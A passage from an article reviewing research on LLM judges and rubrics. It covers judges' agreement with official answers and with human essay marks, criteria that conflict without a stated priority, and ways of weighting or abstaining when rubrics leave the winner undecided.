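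It is also debatable whether emotional tone and citations should have no effect, since the instructions do not exclude either from consideration. In the tone test, both answers to a question are correct and the better one is mainly clearer. A language model rewrites one of them to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. One angry version begins, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" A person might reasonably prefer the other answer. The citations are invented and some are implausible, so a judge may be right to mark an answer down for including one.

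Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that only human judgments of the same answers could settle whether some rewrites change more than the tone. Verdicts on this test depended mostly on the rewrite, because some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others changed almost none. The twelve tests did not cover the stated consequences of a verdict, which Gupta and colleagues studied.

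### Exam answers graded with an official answer

The results are much more favourable when the rubric comes with a correct answer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, in subjects from physics to Chinese. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort. These six configurations then graded all the answers three times. For most questions, the graders received an official answer, criteria with defined levels, or both.

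Lin measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between judges + remaining variance).

The six judges had an intraclass correlation of 0.922 (95% confidence interval 0.815 to 0.966), where 1 means that it makes no difference which judge grades an answer. When Lin averaged the three rounds of grading, the choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Raising a judge's reasoning effort also had almost no effect on its scores, and larger models from the same two developers gave nearly the same scores.

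The judges gave blank answer sheets zero in all 432 gradings and gave the official answers an average of 99% of full marks. They did not favour long answers. Sonnet's answers were more than twice as long as Luna's, but both averaged about 87% of full marks.

To find out which part of the rubric was responsible, Lin removed parts of it for twelve of the questions and had the judges grade the same answers again.

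| Information given to the judge | ICC |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria and levels made no measurable difference, but removing the official answer as well lowered agreement sharply and raised scores by about 7% of full marks. The high agreement is thus good evidence that LLM judges can check an answer against a correct one, but little evidence that they follow written criteria, since they gave almost the same marks without the criteria. A stricter test would keep the official answer but award the points for different parts of it, then check whether the judges' marks change accordingly.

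Three of the twelve questions were essays with no official answer. The six essays on each topic received nearly identical marks whether the judges had a rubric with as many as 26 levels or no guidance. The essays may have been about equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart.

The ICC is also hard to interpret when answers receive similar marks. For six questions with no published criteria, most of them writing tasks, the ICC was only 0.466, although the judges' scores differed no more than on the other questions with several levels. The marks varied so little from answer to answer that ordinary disagreement between judges made up a large share of the total variation.

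### Essays with human marks

No person marked the exam answers, so Lin's results can't show whether the judges would agree with a teacher. One of Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets, a collection of essays by language learners called ELLIPSE, does have human marks. Scoring one rubric criterion at a time, the three LLM judges gave the same level as the human label only 14% to 30% of the time. A single human rater matched the rounded average of the other human raters 51% of the time.

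The LLM judges were much stricter than the human raters. The human labels put 36% of the judgments at level 4 or 5, the top of the scale, while no LLM judge put more than about 4% there. Part of the gap comes from rounding. Almost half of the human averages fell exactly between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up, which raised the labels by about a quarter of a level on average. The judges and Jev also agreed with one another more than with the human labels, both on ELLIPSE and on the other six datasets with ordered levels, so agreement among models is a poor substitute for checking them against people.

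Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters followed conventions that were missing from the rubric given to the models. Teachers may learn in training to accept a few grammatical errors at the top level, while a model given only the phrase "native-like" may not accept them. In that case, the judges could follow the text closely and still give marks that the rubric's users would consider wrong. However, the wording alone does not cause such strict marks. Perplexity's Decider, another decision model, received the same level descriptions and matched the human labels 51% of the time, a result the researchers could not explain.

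LLM judges do not always differ this much from human essay markers. Lin cites Karjus and colleagues (2026), who used LLMs to grade nationwide school-leaving essays against curriculum rubrics and reported agreement comparable to that of human panels. To test whether unstated conventions explain the difference, a developer could give the judge sample essays for each level, or give untrained people the same rubric and check whether they also mark too strictly.

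## Written criteria that conflict without saying which comes first

A rubric may list accuracy and brevity without ranking them. Suppose answer A is accurate but long, and answer B is short but contains an error. A rater can score both answers correctly on both criteria and still choose either one without breaking the rubric. The choice then depends on the rater's own priorities, which the recorded choice doesn't show.

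### When a rubric determines the winner

Give an answer 1 point for passing a criterion and 0 for failing it. If accuracy has weight w and brevity has weight 1 − w, then

A's lead = w × (1 − 0) + (1 − w) × (0 − 1) = 2w − 1.

If the rubric's author would accept any weight for accuracy from 0.3 to 0.7, A's lead can be anywhere from −0.4 to +0.4, so the rubric does not determine whether A or B wins. If the author required a weight of at least 0.6 for accuracy, A would always win by at least 0.2.

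Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, count a verdict as supported only if the same answer wins under every weighting the rubric permits. If the rubric does not mention weights, they apply the Pareto rule, which requires the winner to be better on at least one criterion and worse on none. They call naming a winner without this support, and without stating the priority that decided it, silent value completion.

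Many developers give every criterion the same weight, which is also a choice of priorities. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, give the example of two answers to a question about the capital of France. One correctly names Paris but has no heading or friendly closing. The other has both but is wrong. If correctness, the heading and the closing are the only criteria and count equally, the wrong answer scores two thirds and the correct one scores one third. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem, because an answer can earn credit several times for the same quality. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) adds that equal weights ignore differences in reliability, since a judge can check format more reliably than tone.

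### Conflicts in human preference data

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, studied how often principles leave the choice to the rater, a freedom they call alignment discretion. In one of their examples, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. An assistant that puts accuracy first might list several possible illnesses, while one that puts reducing anxiety first might tell the user to relax and get some sleep.

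The researchers used two public datasets of human choices between answers: the harmlessness part of Anthropic's hh-rlhf, and PKU-SafeRLHF from Peking University. They took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that drew on public input, and had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair better followed each principle. GPT-4o could also say that a principle favoured neither answer. The researchers then defined these measures:

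| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Consensus | At least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other |
| Conflict | Some principles favour one answer and some favour the other |
| Indifference | No principle favours either answer |
| Arbitrariness | Share of consensus pairs on which the rater chose the answer that the principles did not favour |
| Supremacy | When two principles conflict, how often the rater sides with the first |
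| Discrepancy | Share of pairs of principles that two raters rank in opposite orders |

Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. The researchers used these pairs to estimate a priority score for each principle, with the same kind of formula that reward models use for answers:

P(rater sides with principle 1 over principle 2) = logistic(priority of 1 − priority of 2).

In hh-rlhf, people sided most with the principles against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty, and least with being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. No principle won every conflict. This ranking partly reflects the data's purpose of making an assistant harmless. In PKU-SafeRLHF, people chose the better answer overall, and the dataset also includes separate choices for helpfulness and safety. The priorities inferred from the overall choices differed from those inferred from the helpfulness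 choices on 25.6% of pairs of principles, and from those inferred from the safety choices on 32.1%. The question therefore affects which principles seem to matter most, as one would hope when it asks about a specific quality.

The next table compares people with reward models trained on their choices and with general language models used as judges. Discrepancy is how far a model's priorities differ from people's, and it would be about 50% for two unrelated rankings.

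| Rater | Arbitrariness, hh-rlhf | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy, hh-rlhf | Discrepancy, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral 7B reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
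| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

The two reward models reproduced people's priorities fairly well, but the language models that the researchers trained with them did not. Those models differed from people's priorities about as much as before training, or slightly more. Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be enough to pass people's priorities on to an assistant. However, RLHF trained these models to write answers, and the study tested them on comparing answers, so their writing could have moved closer to people's priorities even though their judging did not.

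### Whether the choices were arbitrary

The annotators never saw the 21 principles. Anthropic had largely let its crowd workers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, and Buyl and colleagues applied the principles afterwards. An annotator who went against a consensus among the principles was therefore not disobeying an instruction. They may have chosen carelessly, or they may have had a good reason that the principles didn't cover.

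One principle is also enough to create a consensus. One of the 21 is that an assistant should not act as if it is giving official professional advice. If GPT-4o rates answer A as breaking this principle and the other 20 as favouring neither answer, the consensus is for B. Preferring A because it is clearer would then count as arbitrary.

Some of the disagreements could also be GPT-4o's mistakes. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that applying even a single principle such as "reject cruelty" takes judgment. GPT-4o's arbitrariness is below 1% because the study compares its overall choices with its own readings of the principles, so this figure does not show that GPT-4o is a more principled judge than people.

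On hh-rlhf, the reward models went against the consensus on about 22% of pairs, compared with 29% for people, which suggests that some of the human choices were slips or personal quirks. The remaining 22% is harder to explain as carelessness, since individual mistakes tend to cancel out in training. It may reflect things that people commonly value but the principles leave out. To measure arbitrariness in the ordinary sense, researchers would have to give annotators the principles first and ask them to explain any choice that went against a consensus.

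### Judges told not to pick a winner

Pan and colleagues tested whether LLM judges withhold a verdict when the rubric doesn't determine one. Their benchmark, TradeoffBench, uses simple tasks such as adding numbers or converting units. Each answer passes or fails each of five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. For example, two answers may both correctly say that 66 is larger than 11, but one leaves out a required fact and the other is too long.

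To rule out mistakes in reading the answers, the researchers gave the judges only a list of which answer was ahead on each criterion. For the pair above, the list was "same, A only, same, B only, same". The researchers also set out the Pareto rule in full, telling the judges to return "underdetermined" whenever each answer was ahead on at least one criterion, and not to use weights, priorities or majority voting.

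Six open-weight judges, running without step-by-step reasoning, were correct on all 2,566 pairs with a clear winner and all 289 equal pairs. They still picked a winner in many of the 1,345 pairs where the criteria conflicted. The researchers also swapped the order of the two answers to check whether each judge picked the same one again.

| Judge | Conflicts in which it picked a winner | Conflicts in which it picked the same answer after the swap |
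|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.8% | 0% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4% | 7.6% |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6% | 4.6% |
| Phi-4-14B | 22.4% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-9B | 81.1% | 13.1% |

The judges picked 2,233 winners in the original order, but only 577 of these, about a quarter, stayed the same when the answers were swapped. Most of the unsupported verdicts therefore depended on the order of the answers and did not reflect a stable priority. All 577 consistent choices favoured the answer that was ahead on more criteria, although the instructions had ruled out majority voting. Mistral picked a winner only when that answer came first.

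This experiment, much like the tests of judges with a clear rubric, measures failure to follow an explicit rule. Developers more often ask which answer is better overall and say nothing about trade-offs. Given a prompt like that for 849 of the conflicts, with ties allowed, the same judges picked a winner 97% to 100% of the time. The prompt allowed this, but the judges' priorities had to come from somewhere other than the rubric.

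### What reasoning changes

Letting a judge reason before it answers almost eliminates the rule-breaking, which here means picking a winner when the criteria conflict. Pan and colleagues tested three models on every possible pattern of five criteria, in several formats, with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, the models picked a winner in 2,075 of 9,720 judgments where the criteria conflicted (21%). With reasoning, they did so in only 2, and they still got every pair with a clear winner right.

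However, reasoning cannot reveal a priority that the rubric's author never chose. The researchers gave a more capable judge, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, the full text of the answers. When the prompt included the Pareto rule, the judge picked no winner in any of 400 judgments where the criteria conflicted. When the prompt left the trade-offs open, it picked a winner in 176 of 400 (44%), even though its own scores showed a conflict every time. In 119 of those 176, it did not state the priority that decided the verdict. The output format changed along with the instructions, so the rule alone may not explain the difference.

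A judge can also apply the rule correctly to scores that people would dispute. MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons, includes 23 pairs on which four people all gave the same conflicting scores for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. GPT-6.1-sol and Qwen3.8-27B scored these pairs themselves and then applied the Pareto rule. GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 usable judgments, and Qwen3.8-27B in 35 of 46. Each of these verdicts followed from the judge's own scores, which showed no conflict. The instruction stopped the judges from setting their own priorities, but they still chose the scores.

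### Using someone else's scores

Pan and colleagues also used MultiPref to test how much the source of the scores matters when no LLM is involved. Four people judged each pair of answers on the three criteria, and each chose the better answer overall. The researchers applied the Pareto rule to one person's scores and compared the result with that person's overall choice. They then replaced that person's scores with the average of the other three people's and applied the rule again.

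| Scores used | Disagreement with the person's overall choice |
|---|---|
| The person's own | 0.6% (16 of 2,707) |
| Average of the other three people's | 28.8% (780 of 2,707) |

Averaging does not cause the disagreement. On a smaller set of pairs, disagreement was 29.9% when one other person's scores replaced the average, compared with 0.6% for the person's own scores.

The comparison includes only pairs for which both sets of scores produced a winner under the Pareto rule. Neither set contained a conflict between criteria for these pairs, so the figures do not measure how people resolve such conflicts. The increase comes from people scoring the same answers differently. It is also close to the ordinary level of disagreement between raters, which was about 27% for InstructGPT's contractors, although the tasks and treatment of ties differed.

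Because of the halo effect, the 0.6% figure may overstate how consistent people's criteria are with their overall choices. People clearly preferred one answer overall in 3,515 cases, and their own scores failed to produce a Pareto winner in only 7% of them. The three criteria may seldom conflict, or people may adjust their scores to fit their overall choice. Asking the same person for the scores and the overall choice on different days might separate these explanations, but asking different people would not, because it would add disagreement between raters.

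### Stating the weights

A rubric's author can reduce the rater's discretion by stating a range of weights. Pan and colleagues tested this on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared answers on four criteria and overall. They required each criterion to have a weight between 0.2 and 0.4. If answer A is ahead on three criteria and B on one, A's lead is smallest when B's criterion has the maximum weight:

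0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = +0.2.

A therefore wins under every permitted weighting. If A leads on two criteria, B leads on one and the fourth is tied, A's smallest possible lead is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0, so there is still no verdict.

The Pareto rule produced a winner in 78.0% of about 30,000 comparisons, and adding the stated range of weights raised this to 80.5%. In the newly decided comparisons, the winner differed from people's clear overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% in those the Pareto rule had already decided. So the weights matched most people's priorities but were less reliable than agreement among the criteria.

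Whoever writes the criteria can also prevent the others from overruling one criterion by allowing it more than half the total weight. In another version, safety could weigh up to 0.55. If B was ahead only on safety, A's smallest possible lead became 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1, and the rule gave no verdict. This happened in 238 comparisons that the other three criteria had decided under the first range.

When people writing criteria find it hard to choose numerical weights, they can judge some example conflicts, and an algorithm can keep only the weights that reproduce those judgments. Pan and colleagues tried this with 80 MultiPref raters, using up to four earlier conflicts per person. For two raters, no set of weights fitted their choices. For the others, the resulting weights decided 110 more comparisons. The rater clearly preferred one answer in 106 of these, and the weighted result contradicted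 that preference in 16 (15%). This suggests that a few examples are not enough to determine a person's priorities, or that those priorities change from one request to the next.

Yang and colleagues have a language model choose the weights instead. For each prompt, the model compares every pair of criteria and picks the more important one. It compares each pair in both orders, and if the results differ, the method treats the two criteria as equally important. An algorithm then finds the weights that best fit the comparisons. If the comparisons contradict one another, the model re-evaluates them.

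Weighting the criteria this way improved accuracy over equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on six tests of preferences between answers. Part of the gain may come from tuning, since the researchers chose two of the method's settings separately for each test. The weights also reflect the model's priorities, which may differ from those of the rubric's author. But the model sets the weights without seeing the answers and applies the same weights to every answer, so it can't adjust its priorities to favour a particular one. The rubric's author can also read and correct the weights.

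### Priority orders and abstaining

A strict priority order needs no weights. If accuracy comes first, brevity matters only when two answers are equally accurate. OpenAI partly set such an order for InstructGPT's final evaluations. Its instructions put truthfulness and harmlessness first, but did not say which of the two took priority if they conflicted. A strict order can also give absurd results on a finely graded scale, because a tiny gain in accuracy would outweigh any amount of unnecessary text.

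A looser order requires only that one criterion weigh at least as much as another. In TradeoffBench, an order of this kind that puts correctness first, completeness second and the other three criteria last would settle 496 of the 1,345 conflicts. The other 849 would remain open, including cases where one answer is more complete but the other is correct and the permitted weights allow an exact tie.

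For those cases, a developer can let raters abstain and send the pair to someone with the authority to decide. This keeps a rater's own priority from being recorded as if it came from the rubric. But a reward model trained without the undecided pairs will still make the trade-off, because it gives every answer a single score. It will rank an accurate, long answer against a short, inaccurate one using whatever priority it learned from other examples. Developers who let raters abstain when labeling training data therefore still need to decide some of these conflicts and include them.

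### The case for discretion

Some discretion may be unavoidable even with better rubrics. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) draws on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, to argue that even a clear principle can leave a particular case unsettled. Someone has to decide which facts matter, how broadly to read the principle and how to weigh it against others. More detailed rules leave fewer open cases, but they need interpreting too. The MultiPref results fit this argument, since people scored the same answers differently even on familiar criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness.

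Letting raters decide which criterion comes first can also be useful. A rubric's author might reasonably rank detail above brevity, but someone asking how to stop heavy bleeding needs the first step immediately. A rater who prefers the short answer for that reason serves the rubric's purpose better than one who follows the ranking.

Buyl and colleagues compare raters to judges in court. They cite the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who distinguished rules, which either apply to a case or do not, from principles, which judges have to weigh against each other. They also cite Aharon Barak, who argued that "society cannot attain the rule of law without a measure of discretion". But courts have safeguards that preference data usually lacks. Judges give reasons, other courts can review their decisions, and precedents develop gradually. A rater usually records only a choice, and an assistant trained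 on that choice may repeat the priority behind it in millions of conversations.

The legal comparison is less convincing when Buyl and colleagues object that free speech ranked below operational goals such as being helpful, which they treat as a failure to protect a fundamental right. The principle they tested is that an assistant should not engage in censorship, even when faced with harmful or offensive content. An assistant that declines to write an insult does not stop the user from writing it, so raters can reject this principle without rejecting the legal right to free expression.

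Razeghi wants discretion to be traceable and open to review, for instance through a record of why one principle overrode another. A rubric can state weights and still allow this if its author sets limits in advance and asks raters to explain their choices within them. The two approaches differ on how much a rubric can settle before anyone sees the case. If priorities vary widely between requests, the limits have to be wide, and review depends mostly on the raters' explanations. Those explanations may be unreliable, because people can invent a reason after choosing. They also don't affect the training of an ordinary reward model.

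Razeghi also points out that comparing ready-made answers leaves out some of the ways an assistant can handle a conflict. If a user hasn't said whether they want a short answer or a thorough one, the assistant could ask. A rater can choose that option only if one of the two answers asks the question, so tests on fixed pairs may poorly reflect how an assistant would resolve the same conflict in use.
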